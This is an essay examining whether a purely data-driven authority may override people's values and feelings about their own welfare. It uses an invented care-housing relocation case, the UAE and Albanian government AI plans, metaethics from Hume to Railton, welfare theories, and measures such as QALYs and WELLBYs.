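# Whether a purely data-driven authority may override human values and emotional judgement about what is good for people

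## The claim that data should decide, and the steps it rests on

A data-driven authority is a person, public body or algorithm that decides from measured evidence and formal inference and gives no independent weight to what people value or feel. Some people hold that such authorities should settle questions of human welfare, such as who receives a treatment, which risks a government regulates, or where a frail old person lives. They treat objections based on values or feelings as errors to correct. The view belongs to ethics and political philosophy, but psychology and the philosophy of science are also relevant because it makes claims about what feelings do to judgement and what evidence can establish.

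A data-driven authority that gives feelings "no independent weight" can still use them as data, for example by surveying people on how satisfied they are. But it will not treat a person's "I don't want this" as a reason in itself against a decision the measurements support.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician born in 1646, imagined a universal calculus that would let two opponents end a quarrel by saying *calculemus*, "let us calculate". Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, thought government should compute the general happiness and maximise it. An opinion article from the broadcaster TRT World traces today's government by algorithm to both men and attributes its appeal to the promise of decisions free of whim and prejudice.

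Supporters of letting data decide can point to flaws in human judgement. Many people fear flying more than driving, although a kilometre by car is far more likely to kill them. Officials are partial to relatives and party colleagues, and some take bribes. A formula gives the same answer to the same inputs regardless of the applicant's connections, and an auditor can run it again. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, expressed this ideal in a speech on public procurement (the state's buying of goods and works) that the Albanian Government published. He praised the European Commission's evaluators as people who "leave their hearts at home when they sit at the table".

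The strongest version of the view is also humane. If a rule built on good data would save fifty lives a year and public unease blocks it, fifty people a year die to spare others that unease. A defender can say that she distrusts feelings because she cares about welfare. But she has to argue that formulas are right more often than human judgement, not just more consistent, since a formula with a mistake in it repeats the mistake in every case.

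### An invented case

In an invented case, a city's system forecasts that moving 1,000 frail residents from their own homes into care housing would add an average of 1.5 years to their lives and 0.4 points to their life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10. The city tells the residents this, and 700 refuse to move, saying that home matters more to them.

If those 700 would gain as much as the average resident, they would lose 1,050 years of life in total by staying where they are. They are also forecast to be more satisfied in care housing, so they can't object that the system counts only years. That makes the case a fair test of the claim, and it helps to define some terms.

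A person's *welfare* is how well their life goes for them. A city can measure length of life and reported satisfaction, which are plausibly related to welfare. A *value judgement* is about what is good, fair or important. "Home matters more to me than another year and a half" is a value judgement, while "people in care housing fall less often" is a factual judgement, whether or not it is true. An *emotional judgement* is an evaluation made through a feeling such as fear, compassion or indignation. A woman who dreads the move is evaluating it. Her dread may also include a prediction that the city could check, such as that nobody will visit her there.

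To *override* people is to impose a decision against their considered judgement. The city overrides a resident when it moves them even though they have understood the forecast, thought it over and still say no. It does not override anyone by posting them the forecast, having a nurse recommend the move, or paying for the removal van. The definition specifies considered judgement because stopping someone who has misread the forecast is different and much easier to defend.

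### The argument in five steps

To get from the forecast to moving the 700, a defender of data-driven authority needs something like this:

1. There are facts about what is good for people.
2. Evidence and logic alone can find those facts.
3. The authority finds them more reliably than the people concerned do.
4. Values and feelings that oppose the authority's verdict are errors.
5. Whoever finds the facts more reliably may override the rest.

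Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold, and a single failure is enough to defeat the argument.

If there are no facts about what is good for a person, the city cannot be right about what is good for its residents, even if it forecasts their lifespans perfectly. Steps 2 and 3 would then have no facts to refer to. Suppose instead that there is a fact about whether a longer life in care is better for a given resident than a shorter one at home. The data include the 1.5 years and the 0.4 points, but someone still has to say how much living at home matters compared with them. If that takes a judgement that evidence and logic do not supply, step 2 fails even though step 1 holds.

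The comparison in step 3 may have different answers for different parts of welfare. The city probably knows more than a resident about average survival in care housing, but probably less about who visits her on Sundays and what she would do all day without a garden.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a system that is reliable over many cases can still be wrong in a particular one. If the system is right in four out of five of its disagreements with residents, then 140 of the 700 refusals are correct, yet under step 4 all 700 count as mistakes. A resident can also believe both figures in the forecast and still prefer her home, without contradicting the forecast. To call her wrong, the city needs a claim about how she ought to rank her home against years of life.

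Step 5, the last, goes from knowing what is good for people to being permitted to decide it for them. A dentist knows more about a patient's teeth than the patient does, but still needs consent before pulling one. Political philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy", and its defenders could rely on step 5. Someone who rejects this step can still accept the other four and conclude that the city should inform and advise the residents as well as it can, then leave the 700 alone.

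### Authority, legitimacy and acceptance

The word "authority" has two ordinary meanings. A cardiologist is an authority on hearts, which gives other people a reason to believe her. A court has authority over the parties before it, which means it can give directives that they have a duty to follow. The argument about welfare uses the word in the court's sense. Steps 1 to 3 would at most show that the city's system is an authority in the cardiologist's sense, so the argument needs step 5 to infer the court's kind of authority from the cardiologist's.

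*Legitimacy* is the moral permissibility of holding and enforcing power. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) treat the legitimacy of automated decisions as a relation between the people who exercise power through a system and the people subject to it. They include the system's designers in the first group, along with the officials who use it. In the relocation case, a contractor who chose life satisfaction as the thing to forecast therefore holds some of the power over the residents, so we must also ask whether it is permissible for the contractor to hold it.

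Many social scientists use "legitimacy" differently, to mean the public's belief that a power is rightful, a usage that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) openly adopts it. "Acceptance" is a clearer name for this belief, because people can accept a power that nobody should hold. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as examples of misplaced public approval, since all three seemed reputable until their misconduct came out. They expect the public to make more such mistakes about automated systems, partly because people stop questioning what they deal with every day and because a computed result looks objective.

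Accuracy and fairness are also different from legitimacy. Suppose that the city's forecast is right to the month, that the system is fair at least in applying one rule to rich and poor residents alike, and that four in five voters approve of the move. It is still an open question whether the city may remove an 84-year-old who has said no. Stone and Mittelstadt ask whether someone should have a power before asking whether they use it fairly, because people who argue only about fairness tacitly grant the power. Abiri, who uses "legitimacy" in its other sense, makes a parallel point about performance. Social media platforms gave vastly more people a way to speak, but the public kept asking what right a handful of firms had to set the rules.

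Accuracy is still relevant to legitimacy. A city that relocated people because of a worthless forecast would surely act wrongly. A defender of step 5 may hold that superior accuracy is exactly what makes power permissible, but that is a moral claim and needs a separate argument, which a better accuracy score does not provide.

### The United Arab Emirates and Albania

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit human participation in public decisions. Two governments have announced plans that sound like this, though officials in both countries have since described narrower powers than those announced.

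On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to "agentic AI", software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The first agents, which The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) described in May, have more limited roles in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, where they mostly help staff. The customer-service agent, for instance, finds information for the employee answering the customer.

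On a panel in October, the country's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said that no agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30%, the risk of a mistake was higher than the government would accept. Renewing a passport is the kind of task that suits an agent. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, which covered the same panel, every agent must also log its actions in a central "control tower", and the institution that deploys an agent is responsible if it harms a citizen.

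Al Olama gave two reasons for the line on livelihoods. The first was that nobody yet knows the technology's true capabilities, a doubt about reliability that better systems could remove. The second was that human life and livelihood have no dollar value. This is a value judgement, so better systems would not affect it, and it helps set the boundary within which the agents may decide. A forced move into care housing would presumably fall outside that boundary.

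Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, had already called the plan reckless in April. They imagined a single mother whose childcare benefits stop after an agent flags her bank activity, and who cannot find a human to appeal to. The October rule would forbid an agent to make that decision, if the government keeps to it. They objected more broadly that when a chain of agents acts, nobody can say who decided. The government's reply is the control tower and the rule on institutional responsibility. The official wording had softened by 25 November, when the Cabinet approved a full strategy. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, gives the target as "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations.

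Albania's experiment concerns procurement, where the claim is easier to defend than in the care of old people. Nobody has to leave home, and the main worry is corrupt officials, whom a formula might well improve on. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, a digital assistant on the state's online services portal, a "minister". Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that the bot would award all public tenders. Legally, Diella is not a minister. The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree on the new cabinet does not list Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported a month later that the decree makes Rama himself responsible for the "virtual minister". DW found no evidence that Diella had a real part in decisions.

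Rama later left the final decision with people, saying in the procurement speech that the "competent commission" would go on making it, using the information that Diella provides. But Diella is planned to do a very large share of the work before that point. At a press conference in 2026, which the Albanian Government also published, Rama said that the state was ready to start building the new system after experts had drafted 450 pages of specifications. Diella would collect bidders' data from more than 40 public registries, and would review and evaluate the offers "quickly, accurately, and impartially". If the commission receives a finished evaluation and has no time to redo it, it may decide little in practice, whatever the law provides. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can reopen the evaluation. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that Rama, announcing a second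 system called Gjoni in November 2026, promised that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand.

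## Whether evidence and logic can establish what is good

Even if auditors check the city's forecast by hand and find no mistake, a defender of moving the 700 still needs the first two steps of the argument: that there are facts about what is good for these people, and that evidence and logic alone can find them. The oldest objection to the second step concerns logical validity.

### From the forecast to "ought"

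In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals reason for a while about what is the case and then slide, without explanation, into what ought to be. He thought the leap "altogether inconceivable", as the biologist H. Allen Orr recalls in The New York Review of Books (2011). Orr adds that not every scholar reads Hume this way, but the logical point holds whatever Hume meant. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever all its premises are. The city's argument so far looks like this:

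1. Moving the 700 would add an average of 1.5 years to their lives.
2. It would raise their life satisfaction by an average of 0.4 points.
3. The city has the staff and vehicles to move them.
4. So the city ought to move them.

A resident's daughter can accept lines 1 to 3 and reject line 4 without contradicting herself, though she may be wrong. She would contradict herself if she agreed that every resident is over 80 and that her mother is a resident, but denied that her mother is over 80. More data would not make her rejection of line 4 a contradiction. The city could add that people in care housing fall less often, or that most voters think the city ought to move the residents. The claim about voters contains the word "ought", but it is a fact about what voters think, and she can accept it and still think they are mistaken.

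The argument lacks a value premise, such as "The city ought to do whatever would on average lengthen its residents' lives and leave them more satisfied, whether or not they agree." Adding this premise makes the argument valid, but it also commits the city to any other measure that would best achieve those results, even compulsory swimming. A different premise, "The city ought not to move competent adults who understand the forecast and still refuse," leads just as validly to the opposite conclusion, given that the 700 are such people. Both arguments are compatible with the same forecast, so the city cannot use it to choose between them.

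The is–ought gap doesn't show that there are no facts about what is good. Nobody can deduce anything interesting about tides from premises that have nothing to do with tides, but there are still facts about tides. (Logicians know of trivial exceptions to the gap. "The forecast is accurate" entails "Either the forecast is accurate or the city ought to move everyone", which contains an "ought", but nobody could act on it.) Scientists also rarely deduce their theories from their observations; they accept a theory because it explains the observations well. So the gap rules out a proof from the forecast alone, but it leaves open whether evidence could support a value premise without proving it.

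### Moore's open question

The city might try to avoid the extra premise by taking "good for a resident" to mean "likely to give her a longer and more satisfied life". The forecast would then establish what is good for her. The English philosopher G. E. Moore attacked definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) has a standard version of his argument. The question "Given that he is a bachelor, is he unmarried?" is closed, because anyone who understands it can see that the answer is yes. "Given that this is pleasant, is it good?" is open, because a person can understand it and still reasonably doubt the answer. Moore concluded that "good" does not mean "pleasant", and he expected the same result for any other natural property.

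The city's definition fails this test because a person can sensibly ask, "Granted that the move would give her a longer and more satisfied life, would it be good for her?" In effect, 700 residents have answered no.

The standard reply to Moore is that "Is water H2O?" was once an open question too. People who knew what "water" meant could doubt that it was H2O, even though it was. Two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, and finding this out may take empirical work. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers in the field now think Moore refuted only the claim that "good" can be defined in natural terms. Goodness could still be a natural property that somebody has to discover.

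So the city cannot prove its case by defining goodness, but perhaps it could do so by discovering what goodness is, as chemists did with water. Chemists could analyse water because they already had samples of it, the clear stuff that falls as rain and fills rivers. An investigator who wants to find out what goodness consists in also needs samples, meaning lives or outcomes that are clearly good, and choosing them takes value judgements.

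### Sam Harris and his critics

Sam Harris, an American writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, made the best-known recent attempt to bring values within science in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). Using the summary that Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, gave after the first reviews, one can set the argument out like this:

1. Values concern the well-being of conscious creatures.
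2. The well-being of conscious creatures depends on facts about their brains and the world.
3. Scientists can, at least in principle, discover such facts.
4. So science can determine what is valuable.

The "landscape" of the title is the space of all possible experience, with peaks of flourishing and valleys of misery. Harris allows for many peaks, just as there is no single best food but still a difference between food and poison. He also distinguishes answers in principle from answers in practice, so his argument does not require that anyone can measure well-being precisely today.

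Few critics dispute premises 2 and 3. Harris (2024) defends premise 1 in *Facts & Values* by repeating the book's challenge to imagine a source of value that could never affect anyone's experience. He argues that nobody could care about such a thing. That may be true, but it supports a weaker claim than premise 1. Even if fairness matters only when it affects somebody's life, it doesn't follow that it matters only because it makes lives better. Meacham (2012), who reviewed the book for the magazine Philosophy Now, found another gap. A person who cares about her own well-being isn't committed to caring about everyone's without a further premise.

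Earp (2016), in *Science Cannot Determine Human Values*, makes the simplest objection, that premise 1 is itself a value judgement that no experiment produced. Once people accept it, scientists can tell them what raises or lowers well-being, but scientists could always supply facts relevant to a goal people had already chosen.

Harris calls this the Value Problem and answers it mainly by comparison with medicine. Doctors cannot prove in a laboratory that health is good, or even define health precisely. A vertical leap of 30 inches is no concern in most patients, but it is a bad sign in a basketball player who used to manage 40. Medicine is still considered a science, and homeopaths have no say in its principles. Harris argues that if medicine may assume the value of health, a science of morality may assume the value of well-being.

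Orr's review argues that medicine can show that someone who has decided to live as long as possible ought to exercise, but it cannot show that a long life is the ultimate value. A cardiologist may know exactly how a patient could reach 90, but nothing in cardiology establishes that reaching 90 matters more than staying in her own house.

In 2013 Harris offered $2,000 for the best short essay against his thesis, and $20,000 for one that changed his mind. More than 400 people entered. *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, 2014) includes the winning essay, by the philosophy teacher Ryan Born, and a report by the judge, the philosopher Russell Blackford. Born challenged Harris's comparison of morality with medicine, arguing that medicine could not exist as a subject without the assumption that health is good, but that people can study morality without assuming that well-being is the highest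 good. Many philosophers do, since there are serious rival theories.

Born also rejected Harris's broader comparison between valuing well-being and the respect for logic and evidence that all scientists presuppose. In his view, a commitment to maximising well-being settles the most basic question of ethics before the inquiry starts, whereas respect for evidence leaves open which theory in physics will succeed.

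Harris (2014) was not persuaded, but in his reply, *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, he called his book's subtitle, *How Science Can Determine Human Values*, an "albatross". By "science" he had meant all justified belief about the world, including what a plumber learns by pressure-testing a pipe. He argued that no science derives its judgements from descriptions alone, because every inquiry rests on intuitions it cannot prove. One of his is that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad. He denied that this fixes the findings in advance, since many strange ways of life might turn out to be peaks of well-being. He also treated "should" as a kind of description, so "You shouldn't lie" just means that lying complicates lives, ruins reputations and undermines trust.

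Harris is right that a value premise is not suspect merely because no experiment proves it, and it is hard to see how anyone could seriously doubt that universal agony is bad. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called a closely related claim as obvious as the fact that elephants are larger than mice. But this defence does not work for a purely data-driven authority, because it relies on a moral intuition and such an authority was supposed to need only evidence and logic.

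The intuition that universal agony is bad is also too weak for the city's purposes. Blackford asked in his report whether accepting it commits people to maximising well-being, or to any ranking of all the outcomes in between. It doesn't seem to. A longer life in care housing and a shorter one at home are both very far from the worst possible misery for everyone, so the intuition doesn't seem to settle which is better.

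The argument depends heavily on how broadly Harris defines "well-being". In *Facts & Values* he wants a definition broad enough to cover everything that anyone can care about. Premise 1 is then easy to accept, but living at home and running one's own life count towards well-being whenever residents care about them, so the city has not measured well-being by measuring lifespan and satisfaction. The city's figures might capture well-being on a narrow definition, but premise 1 would then be one of several rival theories of welfare and would need its own defence. The biologist Jerry Coyne, a friend of Harris who finds no moral system better than his, still wrote in *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, that he was not convinced that well-being is an objective standard. He was more concerned with how to trade off different forms of well-being,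 which is also the city's problem.

Harris responds to people who care about something that conflicts with flourishing by imagining a future in which a painless "firmware update" to the brain changes such preferences, and people then see that they had been missing something. Such an update could remove the residents' attachment to their homes, and they would then presumably be glad to have moved. But an update in the other direction would make the 300 willing residents glad to stay, so approval after an update is poor evidence that the update was an improvement. A resident's approval would be better evidence if she had tried both lives with her preferences intact, and the city can offer her that by inviting her to stay in care housing for a month.

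Harris also concedes that "there need be no imperative to be good", and that a person who is wrong about her own good has no obligation to correct the mistake. This counts against step 5, the move from knowing better to overriding people.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Harris also argues that the divide between facts and values is an illusion. In brain scans he and colleagues carried out, similar regions were active when people accepted factual statements and when they accepted ethical ones. Orr replies that if the same regions were active during addition and multiplication, nobody would conclude that the two are the same.

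The American philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that facts and values divide cleanly, and he pointed to words such as "cruel". Calling a nurse cruel both describes and condemns how she treats her patients, and Putnam argued that nobody can separate the description from the condemnation. A person with no feel for what is bad about cruelty would not know how to apply the word to new cases.

If Putnam is right, "It would be cruel to carry her out of the house" can be a sound observation that also counts against doing it. That weakens the view that facts and values are entirely separate, but it does not help the city. An observer needs some grasp of values to see that something is cruel, so a system that admits only value-free measurements will leave such facts out of its data.

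### Goodness as a natural property

Naturalist moral realists hope for the discovery that Moore's argument left open. Realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and naturalists add that these are natural facts, of the kind that empirical inquiry can reach. This view is the best case for step 1 and may also be the best case for step 2.

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) compares goodness with health. Health is a cluster of conditions that tend to support one another. It has no single appearance and no short chemical definition, but doctors learn about it by studying its causes and effects. Boyd thinks goodness is a similar cluster. People have important physical, psychological and social needs, which probably include friendship, shared work, art, recreation and control over their own lives. Meeting one need in moderation tends to help meet the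 others, and mechanisms such as mutual respect and political democracy help keep them in balance. On his view, an action is good to the extent that it helps meet these needs or strengthens these mechanisms.

Which needs belong on the list is an empirical question, and some historical events serve as experiments that help answer it. Boyd argues that people could see the full moral peculiarity of slavery only after they had learned from the first democracies. He aims to show only that this kind of realism is plausible.

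Boyd's view partly supports the city, since he holds that there are facts about what is good and that evidence bears on them. But his list of goods includes control over one's own life, so a forced move damages one of the goods it is supposed to promote, and neither the 1.5 years nor the 0.4 points measures that damage. Boyd also expects some questions about clusters to have no answer. For example, all the facts and all the true theories might not settle whether a marathon runner with asthma is healthier than an office worker with a bad knee. The same could be true of whether a longer life with less control is better than a shorter one with more, and then there would be no fact for the city to find.

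Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, argues that facts and values need not be separate, and offers a theory of what is good for a particular person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels terrible because he is dehydrated and doesn't know it. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, also wants to feel better but knows that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want them. For Railton, that makes clear fluids good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie thinks. This fact is objective, but it depends on what Lonnie is like.

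This could prove the city right. A resident may refuse because she pictures the care housing of forty years ago, and a fully informed version of her might want to go. But that version would still have her temperament and attachments. To know what she would want, the city has to know how much home would matter to her once she knew everything about both lives. The average gains in the forecast do not show this. Her refusal, after she has understood the forecast, is imperfect evidence of it, but probably among the best the city has.

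One objection to Railton's theory is that someone who knew everything might be so unlike the resident, or so depressed by what they knew, that their advice would be worthless to her. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the theory either has difficulty explaining why its verdicts should matter to the person concerned or is circular.

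Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raise a different objection to Boyd. On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word. If a different property regulated its use on another planet, the people there would mean something different by "good" than we do. They and we could not then disagree about what is good, yet it seems obvious that we could. Philosophers still dispute how much such imaginary cases prove.

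### Considered judgements as evidence

Even if Boyd is right, whether his view helps a purely data-driven authority depends on how he thinks people find moral facts. He thinks they use what the American philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. People start with general principles and with considered judgements about particular cases, meaning judgements they make when they are informed, calm and have thought the matter over. When a principle and a judgement clash, they revise one or the other until the whole set fits together.

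The city's principle can go through this process. "Do whatever lengthens lives and raises satisfaction" implies that officials should break up a marriage if the data show both partners would live longer and be more content apart. Almost everyone would reject that, which is a reason to amend the principle. Sometimes the judgement should change instead. A person who feels sure that an old man is better off at home may change their mind on learning that he spends his days there alone and frightened.

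Boyd argues that scientists do much the same when they adjust theories, methods and observations to one another. He treats moral intuitions as trained judgements, like a physicist's hunch about which explanation will work. He thinks ethics also relies on observation, in which he includes introspection and sympathy with other people. The method works only if some of people's starting beliefs are roughly true. Boyd thinks they are, because it is hardly an evolutionary accident that people can recognise many of their own needs. Critics who try to debunk moral intuitions doubt this, but if they are right about all moral intuitions, Boyd's method has no starting point and the city cannot use it either.

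Naturalism supports a broad sense of "evidence" that includes what people value on reflection and what they notice through sympathy. A data-driven authority uses a narrower sense. Its defender might reply that the authority could easily fix this by surveying the residents and adding their considered judgements to the dataset.

That would be an improvement, but it changes the argument. If the 700 refusals are evidence about what is good for the residents, they count against the city's theory of welfare, and the city cannot mark them as errors just because they conflict with it. A chemist whose theory conflicts with the readings of 700 out of 1,000 thermometers needs an independent reason to think those thermometers are faulty. The city might have one for some residents, such as those who misread the forecast, but it would have to look case by case. When a judgement that seemed sound conflicted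 with the theory, somebody would still have to judge which to give up.

### Two views on which measurement could not settle it

Expressivists reject step 1, at least in the sense the city needs. They hold that a person who calls something good is expressing a state of mind that guides action, such as approval or a plan, rather than reporting a property of the thing. When the city's planner says the move would be good for a resident and the resident says it would be bad, they may agree on every measurement and still disagree, as two people do when one wants to sell the house and the other wants to keep it.

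Data can still matter a great deal to an expressivist, because an attitude can rest on a false belief and people often change their attitudes when they learn something. But no measurement could show that one of two fully informed attitudes is the correct one. An expressivist can approve of moving the residents and argue for it passionately, but she can't claim that the data make her attitude correct.

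Non-naturalist realists such as Moore agree with Boyd that there are moral facts but deny that they are natural ones. Many of them hold that facts about what matters are too different in kind from facts about how the world works to be identical to them. On their view, people know the basic moral truths through intuition and careful reflection, somewhat as they know that 2 + 2 = 4, and need observation only to apply them. Critics object that it is unclear how a mind that evolved in the natural world could know facts outside it. Non-naturalists can reply that the same puzzle arises about numbers, and few people give up arithmetic because of it.

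This view seems to support "logic alone" more than expressivism does, because reasoning could in principle establish what is good for the residents. Someone might write down moral axioms and have a computer deduce what the city should do. But axioms about how much a year of life matters compared with a home would have to come from reflection on what is valuable. The city would also need a reason to accept those axioms, and accurate forecasts could not provide one, however many it had.

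## What is good for a person, and what data can measure of it

Suppose the critics accept the value premise that the city should do whatever is best for the residents' welfare. The city still has to know what welfare is before it can measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates what is ultimately good for a person from what is good for her only because it leads to something else. Money is good for most people, but only because of what they can do with it.

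### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, using definitions from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984):

- **Hedonism:** what is best for a person is whatever would make her life happiest.
- **Desire-satisfaction theories:** what is best for her is whatever would best fulfil her desires over her whole life.
- **Objective-list theories:** certain things are good for her whether or not she wants them. Friendship, knowledge and freedom are common candidates.

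*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* sets out Parfit's definitions to propose a broader classification, but these three families are enough to produce disagreement about the 700 residents. Each also has a well-known hard case.

One objection to hedonism is the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, unaware that none of it is real. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be better for almost everyone. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in one study of Nozick's scenario were against plugging in, as were 71% in a study of a shorter version.

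These refusals may not show that people value reality. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) attributes them to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. In an inverted scenario, described again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), participants are told that their present life is the simulation and that they may unplug. People who valued reality for its own sake should want to leave, but De Brigard finds that the answers fit status quo bias better. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) tested a version meant to remove such biases, in which participants chose for a stranger. The share who preferred reality was about 40 percentage points lower than for Nozick's original, and Weijers concluded that the new scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

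The experiments therefore weaken a famous argument against hedonism without showing that hedonism is true. Other cases don't depend on the status quo in the same way. Suppose staff at a care home wrote cheerful weekly letters to a resident and signed them with her estranged son's name. If she never found out, hedonism implies that the letters were simply good for her.

A desire theorist can explain what is wrong with the letters. The resident wants her son to write to her, and he hasn't. But as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, people who have lived with very little for a long time often stop wanting what they cannot get. A woman whose family kept her out of school may not want to learn to read. On a simple desire theory, being illiterate is then bad for her only if it gets in the way of something else she wants. A defender of the theory could count only the desires she would have with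 full information, as Railton does with Lonnie. That helps if she doesn't know what reading is like, but she may know perfectly well and still not care. To discount her indifference, the defender needs some view about what people ought to have.

A resident whose lift broke years ago and who no longer wants to go outside might refuse the move for a similar reason. But people in care housing adapt too, and may report higher satisfaction partly because they have stopped expecting to choose when they eat dinner. Adaptation is therefore a reason to be wary of both the 0.4 points and the refusals.

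Objective-list theorists can easily say that illiteracy is bad for the woman who never learned to read. They have more trouble with someone who is indifferent to an item on the list. A retired watchmaker, for example, might have plenty of chances for company and understand what friendship is, but prefer his workbench. If friendship is on the list, he would be better off in that respect with friends, even if he found them tedious. It is hard to see how friendship could be good *for him* if he cares nothing for it. Some philosophers respond that an item on the list counts only if the person takes some satisfaction in it. Others insist that he is missing something. Either way, somebody has to write the list and decide how much each item matters.

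### What the common measures record

Each of the usual measures of welfare fits some of these theories better than others.

| Measure | What it records | Theory it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life satisfaction | A person's rating of her life as a whole, often from 0 to 10 | The view that welfare is satisfaction with one's life, which is close to a desire theory |
| Momentary mood | How she feels now, or felt yesterday | Hedonism |
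| Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) | Years of life, weighted by health | A desire theory for the weights, with health as the only good it covers |
| Willingness to pay | The most money she says she would give up for something | A desire theory |
| Observed behaviour | What she buys, clicks on or travels to | A desire theory, if people choose what they want |

No single measure in the table fits an objective-list theory well, so a statistician who accepts such a theory has to combine indicators like life expectancy and schooling.

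A person can be satisfied with life but often in a low mood, or the reverse. The philosopher Alexandrova points out in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* that a researcher who relies on life satisfaction cannot identify a constant complainer whose life is going well, and one who measures only mood cannot identify a tortured artist who is doing well, however warmly she endorses her own life. The choice of measure can also change a conclusion about policy. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. On those results, whether making people richer was good for them depended on the measure, though Kahneman later revised the finding about emotions.

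The QALY combines length of life with health:

QALYs = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T

Here T is the number of years a person lives, and q is the health weight for each year, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. The weights usually come from surveys. If people consider ten years with an illness as good as seven in full health, a year with that illness gets a weight of 0.7. A QALY total therefore depends on the preferences of the people surveyed, who may not be the people receiving the treatment. It also leaves out anything other than health, such as having a garden.

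The WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is broader. It is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. For a policy that affects several people over several years:

WELLBYs gained = Σᵢ Σₜ (satisfaction of person *i* in year *t* with the policy − her satisfaction without it)

British officials can convert this figure to money using HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which recommends £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At the recommended value, a programme that raises one person's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is worth £2,600 a year. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower end of the range is meant to be consistent with the official value of a QALY. The upper end comes from research on what people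 would pay for more life satisfaction, so the valuation depends partly on evidence about preferences.

Willingness to pay and life satisfaction can give very different values for the same event. Anglian Water, an English water company, commissioned research on flooding that used actual incidents among its customers. HM Treasury used the estimated effects on life satisfaction to value a sewage flood inside a home at £145,220 per property, while a survey of what people would pay gave £101,500. For sewage floods outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. One reason may be that the satisfaction data came from people who had been flooded, while survey respondents were valuing a reduction in a hypothetical risk. But the values might differ even with perfect data, because what people would give up to avoid something is a different quantity from how satisfied they are after it happens.

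### Clicks and stated preferences

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, advises officials to infer how much people value something from their behaviour. To value green space, for instance, officials can compare house prices near parks with prices elsewhere. The manual recommends asking people what they would pay only when robust data on behaviour are unavailable, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent.

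Social media companies use behaviour in a similar way when they rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or linger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

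Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the ratings are). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Users seemed to prefer this ranking, judging by their behaviour, but their ratings showed only a slight preference for it overall and the opposite preference for political tweets.

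This is decent evidence that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want on reflection, but the differences in ratings are small. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers looked at each user's feed at no more than a few moments. A person can also want to see something she doesn't think is good for her.

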